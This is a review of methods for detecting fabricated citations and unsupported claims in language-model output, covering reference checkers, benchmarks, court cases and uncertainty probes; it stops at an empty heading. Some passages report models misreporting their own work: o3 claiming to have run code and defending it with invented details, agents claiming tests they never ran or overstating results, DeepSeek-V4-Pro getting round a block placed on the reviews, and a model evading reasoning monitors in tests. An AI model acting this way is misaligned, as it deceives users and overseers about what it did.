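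Artificial test sets can greatly understate how often a checker wrongly flags correct references. Shi and colleagues made 2,500 false references by altering real ones. They argue that this artificial set resembles real life because GPTZero caught 72% of the false references in both it and a real-world set. But GPTZero flagged only 17% of the correct references in the artificial set, compared with 47% in the real-world set. GPT-5.2 flagged none in the artificial set and nearly half in the real-world set.

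This matters for CiteTracer because the main test of its false alarms used artificial data. Li and colleagues took entries from databases, changed one field in some of them and reformatted others without making them wrong. CiteTracer caught nearly all the false references. It flagged 3.3% of the correct ones as hallucinated when it received them as structured data and 6.8% when it read them from a PDF.

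Li and colleagues also tested CiteTracer on 957 references that conference organisers had judged to be fabricated. It labelled 929 as hallucinated and the other 28 as uncertain. The set contains no correct references, so a program that labelled every reference as hallucinated would have scored higher.

Experiments that removed parts of these systems suggest that how they compare fields matters as well as which records they find. When Tong and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the same records but asked for both verdicts in one step, its F1 for detection fell from 84.1% to 64.3%. In CiteTracer, replacing the three judges with a single general one reduced the F1 for uncertain references from 95.8% to 20.8%. GPT-5.5 without CiteTracer recognised only 3.9% of the references in which a minor detail was missing from every database, and labelled most of them false.

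Without academic databases, CiteAnchor's success rate at tracing sources fell from 74.7% to 53.2%. Removing search engines had little effect on tracing but lowered the detection F1 score to 73.4%.

CiteAnchor wrongly flagged only 1.9% of correct references, but if these errors were independent, about 61% of papers with 50 correct references would receive at least one false flag. False references made up 14% of the CiteAudit set. If they made up only 1%, about 30% of CiteAnchor's warnings would be right.

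### How an invented reference comes to look real

An invented reference can seem real when other documents repeat it. Once an author posts a paper online, search engines index its bibliography. Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, also lists works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Someone who searches for the invented title may find such an entry and take it as proof that the work exists, even though the entry only repeats the reference.

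CiteAudit accepted the Chen Zhu reference because a web page reproduced its title and authors. GPT-5.6 Luna also accepted it, with and without web search. CiteAnchor rejected it because its identifier led to a different paper and no database had a record of the cited work.

Ansari traced another invented reference, found in a NeurIPS paper, to an earlier preprint. The NeurIPS paper cited "Neuralrgb-d", supposedly a 2022 conference paper on estimating depth from images. The first version of a preprint by Beltran and colleagues contained the same reference, which they corrected in later versions. Ansari suggests that a language model learned the reference from that preprint and reproduced it, but the NeurIPS authors could also have copied it themselves. The text doesn't show which happened.

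Copying is common enough to make this plausible. In a survey by Xu and colleagues with 94 valid responses, 41.5% of authors admitted to pasting bibliographic entries without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they did not thoroughly check references.

The usual safeguards miss most invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of them pass arXiv's moderation, which doesn't systematically check bibliographies. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with untraceable references to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

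Researchers who count invented references can also miss those that have been repeatedly copied. When a title was missing from their databases, Zhao and colleagues accepted it as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. This rule correctly accepts obscure works that no database lists, but it also accepts an invented work if enough people have copied it. CiteAnchor avoids this by ignoring entries that come only from reference lists.

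Agreement on a reference is better evidence that it is real when the sources are independent. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports that 16.5% of references were accurate overall, compared with 95.6% of those that at least three models gave. Different models seldom invent the same title by chance, but they could still agree on a false reference if it had spread widely enough to be in all their training data.

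### Screening at conferences

Conferences began to act on these checks in 2026. ICLR, a leading AI conference, rejected 647 submissions without review because of fabricated references, according to Li and colleagues. ICML, a machine-learning conference, and ACM CCS, a security conference, announced similar policies. Tong and colleagues report that ICLR and NeurIPS both used automated checks that year and passed flagged references to human reviewers.

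Human review is necessary because most suspicious references turn out not to be fabricated. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose listed authors seemed to differ from the publisher's records. In 229 cases the reference was correct and the publisher's data was wrong, for instance because software had turned the name "Chesñevar" into "Ches nevar". Another 188 were acceptable variants. The researchers later searched for the 464 references that looked most likely to be fabricated, and confirmed that 30 were.

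Denny and colleagues report that arXiv has proposed lengthy bans for authors who submit fabricated references, and that one journal bars them from resubmitting the work. Li and colleagues recommend that a person check every flagged reference before an editor makes any decision, and that editors not treat a bibliographic error as proof of misconduct.

Authors whose references are wrongly flagged can respond more easily if they know which field failed and which record the checker used. If the author list doesn't match, they can send the title page of the cited paper, which is better evidence than a database entry. Records may also differ because a researcher has changed their name since publication. If the checker found no record, the authors may need to supply a copy of the work or a library's catalogue entry, which could take time for an old book or a paper in a small journal.

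Denny and colleagues recommend that tools explain each flag and that authors see this feedback before their paper goes out for review. Authors could then correct real mistakes or contest false alarms while the paper is still under consideration. If a paper is rejected without review, even a successful appeal might come too late for that year's conference.

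## Does the source, or the record of the work, say what the model says it does?

In a content-grounding failure, a real source doesn't support the claim it is cited for. Checking the bibliographic details can't detect this, so someone has to read the source.

The same problem arises when an AI agent, a model that can run programs and use other tools, reports on a job it has done. Most of the steps it describes are real, but the report may include a test that the agent never ran.

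### From the citation to the passage

Suppose a model cites a real paper and writes that a 2021 trial found a drug "reduces heart attacks in adults by 30%". To check this, a reader needs the full text, because an abstract leaves out most details and a search engine shows only a few lines. The version also matters, because a preprint may report different numbers from the published article.

The reader then has to find the relevant passage. Searching for a distinctive number or term is quick, but it may miss a result that the paper gives in a table or in different words. If no passage deals with the claim, the claim is missing from the paper rather than contradicted by it.

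If the model used quotation marks, the reader compares the quoted words with the passage. A program can do this if it ignores differences in line breaks, hyphens and the style of quotation marks. It should also show any words the quotation left out, because dropping "not" or "in mice" can change the meaning even if every remaining word is exact. The model may also attribute a complete quotation to the wrong speaker. Judges often set out the losing side's argument before rejecting it, so a model could quote the judgment accurately but credit the court with a view it rejected.

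Models mostly paraphrase, so comparing words usually doesn't help. The reader has to decide whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. Suppose the paper states that the drug "may reduce" heart attacks in men over 60 who have already had one, and that 1.4% of treated patients had another within a year, compared with 2.0% of the rest.

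| | Model's claim | Passage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Adults | Men over 60 with a previous heart attack | Too broad |
| Number | 30% | From 2.0% to 1.4% | Correct as a relative reduction |
| Certainty | "Reduces" | "May reduce" | Too strong |

The claim doesn't follow from the passage, although both concern the same drug and the same result. The number is correct but easy to misread, because the drug prevented only 0.6 heart attacks per 100 patients.

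Entailment also doesn't always hold in reverse. If a drug works in every age group, it works in people over 60, but a finding that it works in people over 60 doesn't entail that it works in younger adults. A model that broadens a finding can therefore make an unsupported claim without contradicting the source.

### How often cited sources fail to support the claim

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to measure these failures in conversations. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research, and 200 on coding. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. After the tested model answers, a second model plays the user and generates two follow-up questions. Every question includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

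For the three subjects other than coding, a program extracts claims that have both a reference and some content to check. It searches the web up to five times for each claim, and at each step it can open two web pages and a PDF. It selects up to about 1,500 words of the most relevant passages, and GPT-5-mini judges whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. If the model can't decide, another model with unrestricted use of web search takes over. SAFE, the older checker that uses Google, reads only the short extracts in the search results, so it can miss evidence deep inside a paper.

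Under the instructions for legal claims, which resemble those for research and medicine, the judge must fail a claim unless the source supports every part of it, and may not infer anything. A high failure rate therefore doesn't mean that most of the claims are false, since some may be true but go a little beyond the cited source. However, the judge does not count a claim as a hallucination when the source's page won't open.

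Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking the judge on more than 120 claims from ten research answers. The table shows how often each pair of verdicts agreed.

| Comparison | Is the reference correct? | Does the source support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
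| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All three automatic methods were at least 9 points worse at judging content than at judging references. HalluHard's judge was the best on content, but its verdicts differed from the students' on about one claim in eight. If they differed as often across the whole test, HalluHard's failure rates could be up to 12 points too high or too low.

Fan and colleagues then sampled up to 1,500 claims per model in each of the three subjects. These are the results for research questions.

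| Model | Reference failures | Content failures | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% |

The content column includes nearly all the reference failures, because a source that doesn't exist can't support a claim. Subtracting those failures leaves the claims that cite a real, correctly identified source that doesn't support them. For Claude, web search halved these from 45.4% of all claims to 22.6%. For GPT-5.2, search removed most of the bad references but barely changed the share of claims that went beyond a real source, from 47.2% to 46.2%.

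The models could not open PDF files directly from search results, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited more encyclopedic pages while GPT-5.2 cited more papers. Claude's advantage may therefore come partly from citing sources it could open.

Search made less difference on legal questions. It lowered Claude's overall failure rate from 44.8% to 33.0%, but GPT-5.2's rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. More reasoning helped GPT-5.2 more than search did, cutting its legal failure rate from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at the highest setting. Claude's stayed at about 45% at every setting tested.

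A model can also open the right source and still misreport it. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, reports that models given relevant text still frequently added unsupported statements or contradicted the text.

An uncorrected error can also return later in the conversation. On research questions, 20% of the incorrect references in GPT-5.2's first answers reappeared in later answers, compared with 4% of Claude's. A user who plans to ask several follow-up questions should therefore check the first answer before continuing.

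For coding, the judge looked for software that doesn't exist, and it found invented details of functions more often than invented packages. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, the code calls `json.loads`, a real Python function for reading data, with an option it doesn't have, `ignore_comments`. Running the code would expose this partial fabrication at once.

### Obscure works and invented ones

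Fan and colleagues ran a separate test to see when models guess. They wrote 350 short questions, some about things that do not exist and others about obscure real ones. For example, they asked for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar, and for the gallery that represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", an artwork they had made up. The obscure real items also included research papers with fewer than 50 citations each.

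Models tended to decline the questions about invented artworks and papers but to guess at those about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure works, unlike invented ones, leave some traces in the training text, enough to make a guess worthwhile. This fits the evidence that a familiar name can stop a model from declining to answer even when it lacks the fact it needs.

The obscure questions were about details such as a paper's authors, year or identifier, not its findings. But the result suggests that a checker with little time should start with claims about little-known papers rather than famous ones, even after confirming that the papers exist.

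### Newer models

The newest models in the HalluHard study came out in December 2025, and later models make fewer factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the flagged error. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model did better than any earlier Claude on nearly every measure of honesty. Neither result shows how often a cited source fails to support a claim.

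Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, come closer, because they compare what agents write with a specific document. Their test set has more than 9,000 medical questions from Cochrane reviews, in which experts gather the studies on a question and weigh them together. An agent searches the web and writes its own conclusion. A program then splits that conclusion into facts and marks each one as supported by the review, contradicted by it or not supported. The precision score penalises contradictions twice:

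precision = share supported × (1 − share contradicted)

If a conclusion contains ten facts and the review supports six, contradicts one and doesn't mention three, the conclusion's precision is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. Recall is the share of the review's conclusions that the agent included.

The best of eight systems, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, had an F1 of only 33.7%. The researchers blocked access to the reviews so that the agents had to work from the underlying studies. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, bypassed the block by requesting a review through its identifier, which it had memorised. Public tools, including Google AI Overview and OpenEvidence, could find the reviews and scored somewhat higher, at 36.1% to 52.2%, but they still left out important findings and sometimes contradicted the review.

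These scores don't measure how often agents fabricate, because an agent loses points for omissions, and a fact missing from the review may have good support elsewhere.

The study also shows that it can be hard to judge whether a long document supports a claim. Two medical experts gave the same label to only 69% of the agents' facts, and the automatic judge agreed with them about as often. The students in the HalluHard study agreed on 92.5% of claims, but they had only two labels to choose from, and a Cochrane review may contain dozens of findings with different degrees of certainty. When experts disagree this often, a tool that returns a single verdict hides the uncertainty. Showing the passage beside the claim would let users judge for themselves.

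### Real cases with invented quotations

Lawyers in the United States support their arguments with earlier court decisions. They cite a case mainly for its holding, the legal rule that the court applied to decide it. A model may invent a case, or it may cite a real case and invent a quotation or holding.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI, along with a few in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed. He sorts the errors into fabricated material, false quotations and misrepresented sources. The entry for *Geddes v. LoanCare* lists two false quotations and no invented cases. The lawyer had to pay $1,000, and the court referred the matter to the bar. In *Ligon v. Meta*, a man representing himself received a warning for misrepresenting one case.

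Of the 50 most recent decisions in the database in early May 2026, 48 had a label for the kind of error. Twenty-one of these involved at least one false quotation or misrepresented source, but only six involved no fabricated material. False accounts of real cases may be undercounted, because a judge's clerk can discover in a minute that a case doesn't exist but has to read a real decision to find that its holding was misstated.

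These errors can get past a judge. The database lists both the prosecutor and the judge in *Payne v. State* as having relied on AI, and records two invented cases and two misrepresented ones. The Supreme Court of Georgia threw out the trial court's order and sent the case back.

The database grew from 712 decisions at the end of December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). But the quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the last quarter. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools.

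Part of the fall may come from delays in finding cases. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026. That is 232 more than the database contained at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have added many decisions months after courts issued them. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

Subtler errors may also be replacing fake citations, a possibility raised in the headline of a *Texas Lawyer* report that Robert links to. Better search tools would have this effect if they worked as they did for GPT-5.2 on research questions, where they removed invented references but left false descriptions of real ones.

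Specialised tools reduce the problem without eliminating it. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025), a Stanford study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), tested legal research products that search a database of real law before they answer. It found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of their answers, counting an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

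HalluHard took many of its legal questions from the Stanford study, but it reports percentages of claims, while the Stanford study reports percentages of whole answers. If each claim had a one-in-three chance of failing, independently of the others, more than 85% of answers with five claims would contain at least one failure. The products in the Stanford study are also older than the tools on sale in late 2026.

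Courts have since seen errors from such products. In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, examined the 587 US entries involving lawyers. Only 117 named a tool, and roughly 30 to 40 of those named a product made for lawyers. These counts can't show which tool is safest, because nobody knows how many lawyers use each one without incident. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the appeals court warned that risks remain even with tools from trusted legal companies.

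Removing a false reference still leaves the claim it was supposed to support without a source. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted invented cases from a document but left in the statements of law that had relied on them. According to Vaquill, the court held that this was not a correction and called it a coverup. A checker who finds a bad citation should look for another source for the claim and delete the claim if they can't find one.

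If the cited case exists, the checker needs the full decision. Searching it for the quoted words shows whether they appear and, if so, whether they come from the majority, a dissent or a summary of one side's argument. The checker also has to look for later decisions, because a case may state what the lawyer claims but no longer be good law. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a federal judge who found false citations and false holdings in three filings. The judge barred the lawyer from the case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in costs.

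### When an agent describes its own work

An agent's report on its own work has no published source to look up. If a user asks an agent to analyse some data, the agent may load the file, calculate an average and then write that it also checked for outliers when it did not. A reader who sees the correct average has some reason to believe the rest.

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Transluce, 2025) reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation it claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT. When users questioned such claims, the model often defended them with further invented details.

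Developers now measure how often their models misreport their own work. OpenAI gave its models coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, and counted false statements about completed actions, checks, tool access and work still running in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the task called for a web search but the search tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

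These ratios show an improvement between two models, but not how often either one misreports its work to ordinary users. OpenAI selected the coding tasks to provoke false reports and left out the standard instructions that discourage such reports in its own products.

An agent can also do all the work and still overstate what it achieved. Suppose a user asks an agent to invent a training method as good as the best published one. In the agent's experiments, its method achieves only a small part of the published method's gain, but its write-up describes the two as comparable. Confirming that the experiments took place would not expose the problem, because they were real.

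### What logs, saved outputs and reruns can settle

Suppose an agent is asked to fix a bug in a program that handles dates. It reports that it fixed the bug, that it ran all 240 tests and 238 passed, and that the other two were failing before it started. Checking each claim requires different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| It corrected the date function | The file before and after the change, and a test that used to fail |
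| It ran all 240 tests | The log of commands |
| 238 passed | The saved output of that command |
| Two were already failing | A run of the same tests on the old version |

A log is most useful when the software that carries out the agent's commands writes it automatically. If the agent writes its own log, an invented step can appear in both the log and the report. If a test command is missing from a complete automatic log, the command did not run, whereas a paper that a web search doesn't find may still exist. The missing entry would prove much less if the agent could also work on another machine that kept no log.

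Saved test output can match the model's report and still be out of date. An agent may run the tests, get 238 passes and then edit the program again, so the output applies to an earlier version. A reviewer can detect this by comparing the time of the last edit with the time of the test.

Running the tests again shows whether the result holds now. For a program that always gives the same output for the same input, a different result means the report was wrong or something has changed since. Other work is harder to repeat. Training a model twice can give different scores because training starts from random values, and a web page the agent read yesterday may have changed. Even if a rerun gives the same result, the user needs the log to check that the agent ran the test the first time, because it could have invented a number that happened to be right.

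Some claims about the work can't be fully checked against the log. If an agent writes that it "carefully reviewed" a contract, the log can show that it opened the file and how much of the text it loaded, but not whether it noticed an unusual clause. A user could ask the agent to list each clause with a quotation. The user could then compare the list with the contract, which tests the quality of the review without having to establish how carefully the agent worked.

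The reasoning that a model writes before its answer is not a dependable record of its work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. This evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show that the model hides things in ordinary work. It is still a good reason to use the log, rather than the model's account, to check what the model did.

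Detecting an overstated conclusion requires the same entailment check used for a cited paper, but against the saved results instead of the cited passage. Suppose an agent tries 20 changes to a training method and reports only the one that seemed to help. If none of the changes has a real effect, but each has a 5% chance of appearing to help, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to. A reader could find the other 19 attempts in the log and then ask for a new run of the chosen method on fresh data.

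## Can signals from the model itself point to the false detail?

Looking up every claim in an answer takes time, and some have no accessible source. Several methods instead test for signs that the model was guessing. Some involve repeating the question and checking which details change, while others measure the model's internal activity as it writes.

### Asking the same question again

A model that has learned a fact well should give the same answer each time. If it is guessing, its answers will often differ, as when DeepSeek gave three different wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) built a detector on this idea in *SelfCheckGPT*. They had GPT-3 write a passage, then 20 more from the same prompt. In the best version of the method, ChatGPT judges whether each new passage supports each sentence of the original. A sentence's score is the fraction of new passages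 that don't support it.

Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 passages, mostly about people, in which annotators had labelled 1,908 sentences. They measured precision averaged over all levels of recall, a metric on which guessing scores the base rate. The method scored 93.4% at finding false sentences, compared with 73.0% for guessing. In passages that were not wholly invented, it scored 53.2%, compared with 29.7%.

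The second result is closer to partial fabrication, but the targets were only the sentences that annotators had labelled entirely false. The published counts imply that a sentence with a smaller error counted as a non-target, just like a correct one. The score therefore doesn't show how well the method finds one wrong date in an otherwise true sentence. Comparing the sentences with a paragraph from Wikipedia instead of the 20 samples raised the score to 65.3%. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) scores individual facts across the samples, then combines those scores into sentence scores, and reports results comparable to those of the leading sampling methods.

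Samples can also differ in wording but not in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by sorting the samples into groups. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. The method then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

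semantic entropy = −Σ P(*c*) log P(*c*)

P(*c*) is the probability that an answer falls in group *c*, and the sum runs over all groups. If the model's probabilities are not available, P(*c*) can be the share of samples in that group.

Suppose a model writes that Anna Keller designed a certain bridge and that it opened in 1931. A checker asks the model about each detail ten times.

| Question | Answers | Entropy |
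|---|---|---|
| Who designed the bridge? | Anna Keller (10) | 0 bits |
| When did it open? | 1931 (4), 1932 (3), 1934 (2), 1937 (1) | 1.85 bits |

The second figure is −(0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1). Ten different years would give 3.32 bits. The name stays constant and the date varies, so the date is the detail to look up. If the checker had instead sampled the whole sentence ten times, the answers would also have formed four groups with an entropy of 1.85 bits, but the score wouldn't have shown whether the name or the date was in doubt.

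Farquhar and colleagues therefore split longer texts into claims first. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim might answer, and the original model answers each question three times. The method calculates the entropy of each question's answers together with the original claim, then averages over the six questions. On 150 claims, 45 of them false, from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, this method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

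The procedure needs about 20 prompts per claim, not counting the comparison of answers, while FActScore needs about one. The questions are its main source of error because they sometimes miss an obvious part of the claim. If only one of the six questions asks for the date, averaging weakens the evidence that the date is wrong.

The method works best on questions with a single answer. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, its average AUC was 79%, compared with 69% for a version that treated every difference in wording as a different answer. The method can still group answers incorrectly. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

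### How an average hides one bad detail

Suppose a detector gives 19 claims in an answer a confidence of 0.95 and the twentieth a confidence of 0.40. The average is:

(19 × 0.95 + 0.40) ÷ 20 = 0.92

An answer with 19 claims at 0.95 confidence and one at 0.40 has an average confidence of about 0.92, the same as an answer with all 20 claims at 0.92 and no weak point. The average is also a poor guide to whether the whole answer is true. If the confidences are accurate and the errors independent, the chance that all 20 claims in the first answer are true is 0.95¹⁹ × 0.40, or about 15%.

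Reporting the lowest confidence instead of the average would reveal the problem, but the reader would still need to know which claim it belongs to. The other 19 claims, at a confidence of 0.95 each, should also contain about one error between them. The lowest-confidence claim is therefore the best place to start checking, but finding it true or false doesn't show whether the others are true.

### Reading the model's internal activity

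As a model writes each token, it computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that estimates something from those numbers. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to estimate whether each token belongs to an invented entity, such as a name, date or citation. Their simplest probe is:

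*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the hidden state, training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. This adds almost no computation to generating the answer, so software could highlight a doubtful date as it appears.

A probe can run without an outside source, but training it requires one. Obeso and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web for the entities in thousands of long answers and label each entity as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. They then merged the last two labels. The probe is therefore trained to flag details that a search could not settle as well as those that the evidence contradicts, so it may also flag obscure details that are true.

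The labels are also imperfect, so some apparent mistakes by the probe may be mistakes in the labels. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of them. When the researchers planted errors in passages from Wikipedia, Claude caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the entities they had not changed.

In a phrase such as "born in 2002", only the last two digits may be wrong. Training therefore gradually shifts its emphasis from every token in an entity to the highest-scoring one, whose score becomes the entity's score. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. Its last column gives the share of invented entities each method caught in factual answers when it wrongly flagged 10% of the supported entities.

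| Method | AUC, long factual answers | AUC, long medical answers | Invented entities caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, adapted to long answers | 71% | 60% | 39% |
| Simple probe | 87% | 87% | 65% |
| Probe with adapters | 90% | 91% | 72% |

The adapters are small trainable additions to the model's own layers. They improve detection but can also change what the model writes, so Obeso and colleagues recommend a training penalty that keeps its output close to the original model's. With that penalty, a smaller Llama model kept nearly all of the improvement in detection.

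The probes had not seen the medical questions in training, so they were not just learning one set of topics. The length of the training answers mattered more. Probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUC about 10 points lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Long answers are harder to label, but a developer who wants to find one false detail in a biography needs to train on them. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports further gains from probes that can learn more complex patterns than a weighted sum.

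Probes also worked on text from other models. Across five models, a probe's AUC was usually only 2 to 4 points lower on another model's answers than on its own model's answers. Probes on larger models were better detectors, and every probe did worse on answers from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models state true facts that a smaller model hasn't learned and can't tell from inventions.

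The main weakness of looking for invented entities is that a false statement may contain none. In the biography that combined three men called John Hemming, the school, the college and the dates were all real. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not designed to detect errors in how real entities are related, although their labels sometimes cover a whole phrase when the error is not in a single name or date.

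### From validation to ordinary use

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used two probes on Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The first marks where each checkable claim begins and ends, and the second estimates whether the claim is false. In validation, the second probe had an AUC of 94%. When both ran on new answers with a fixed threshold, 85% of their flags were correct, but they caught only 56% of the false claims.

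The 94% and 56% figures aren't directly comparable because AUC and recall measure different things. The task was also harder in use, because the second probe depended on the first to find the claims, whereas in validation Gemini 2.5 Pro had marked their boundaries. Further training had also changed the model that the probes were reading by then.

When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Of the false claims that the probes caught, it corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and left 42% unresolved. The probes also missed some, so the system dealt with only about a third of all false claims. Inserting the corrections into the answer while Gemma was still writing it had a larger effect, because the text that followed contained fewer errors. This fits the evidence that a model's earlier errors affect its later ones.

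In total, the system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, as graded using Gemini, which had also supplied the training labels. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand, but any consistent Gemini errors could affect both the training and the final score.

In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tried to find the exact token where a false passage begins. Such tokens made up only 2.4% of the text in their main test, so random guessing would have an average precision of 2.4%. Their probe reached 36%, about the same as an earlier method that uses the model's attention patterns (37%). At its usual threshold, 54% of the tokens the probe marked were correct, but it found only 23% of the starting points. When it missed a starting point, it might still mark a later part of the same false passage.

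### True and false claims in one sentence

*Better Together* (Kletz, Mitrović and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can separate the true part of a sentence from the false part. It introduces a dataset called Lucifer, built from claims that people had already checked. The larger part of the dataset has 1,000 sentences that join a true claim to a false one with "while", such as one stating that the Taj Mahal attracts significantly fewer than 7–8 million visitors a year while Warren Beatty produced the film *Reds*.

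The other 100 sentences are handwritten and combine the claims more closely. In one, the Eagles broke up in 1976, the same year that Mao Zedong died. Mao did die in 1976, but the band broke up in 1980. The handwritten set has 25 sentences for each combination of true and false claims, including both true and both false.

Kletz and colleagues gave the sentences to five small open models. Asking the models to correct a sentence generally worked better than asking them to mark the errors. A model succeeded on a sentence only if it changed the false claims and left the true ones alone. A majority vote of the five models succeeded on 56% of the 1,000 automatic sentences, and the best single model succeeded on 53%. On the handwritten sentences, the best model succeeded on 48%.

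One model was right on 84% of the sentences with two true claims but only 8% of the mixed ones, as we would expect from a model that rarely changes anything. It would have scored well on a test of only true sentences.

The order of the claims also made a difference. The best model on the handwritten set handled 17 of 25 mixed sentences correctly (68%) when the true claim came first, and 8 of 25 (32%) when the false claim came first. Two other models showed the same pattern, but one showed the reverse.

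Part of this effect may occur because correcting one claim can change another. The dataset includes the sentence "Vincent van Gogh is from Slovenia, which is bordered by the Adriatic Sea." Four of the models replaced Slovenia with the Netherlands and the Adriatic with the North Sea. Their new sentence was true, but it was not a success because it removed the true claim about Slovenia. These models received written instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a probe would have found the false part more reliably.

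### Errors that stay the same

Repeated sampling can't expose an error that the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looked for questions to which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 samples and in its main response. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Consistent errors will therefore tend to make up a larger share of mistakes as models improve.

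Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUC of 82% to 92% on errors that varied between samples, but 36% to 54% on consistent errors. The AUC can fall below the 50% expected from guessing because consistent errors have almost no entropy, while some correct answers vary a little and so look less reliable. This result partly follows from how Tan and colleagues chose the errors, but a user who treats agreement between samples as proof would also accept consistent errors.

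Probes lost less performance on consistent errors. Those trained and tested on the same kind of question had an AUC of 86% to 96% on errors that varied and 75% to 86% on consistent ones. Adding a probe on a second model raised the AUC on consistent errors to 81% to 93%. Different models seldom make the same consistent errors. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that one Qwen model consistently got wrong.

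A model can also keep getting a question wrong while giving a different wrong answer each time. Kim and colleagues distinguish errors that rewording the question corrects from those that persist under every wording. DeepSeek's three birthdays would be the second kind if every other wording also produced a wrong date, but repeated sampling would still expose them because the dates differ. Kim and colleagues call errors that no rewording corrects "confabulations", while Farquhar and colleagues use the same word for errors that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next.

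In total, 36% of the wrong responses stayed wrong across ten wordings and instructions that asked only for an answer. When one of the instructions also allowed the model to say "I don't know", the figure fell to 4%, mostly because the model expressed uncertainty about those questions at least once. Offering that option is an easy first step, but the errors that remain are hard to detect. Kim and colleagues found that seven detectors based on uncertainty missed an average of 50% of them, compared with 36% of the errors that rewording could correct. Results varied widely, with detectors that read internal activity doing best on the persistent errors and those that relied on the model's own expressions of doubt doing worst.

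Some persistent errors come from the training data. If a false date appears on hundreds of web pages, a model can learn it as firmly as a true one and repeat it with no sign of doubt. Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy can't detect such errors. A second model won't help if it learned from the same pages.

A checker can also make the opposite mistake and flag a fact that is true but rare. In the bridge example, the entropy of the opening date would still be 1.85 bits if 1931 were correct. The date may have appeared once in the training data, enough to make it the most common answer but not to rule out the others. Details about little-known people and papers are more likely to be wrong, but they are also more likely to be flagged when they are right. A checker who deleted every uncertain detail would therefore lose many of the true details that are hardest to find elsewhere.

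### When the model is closed

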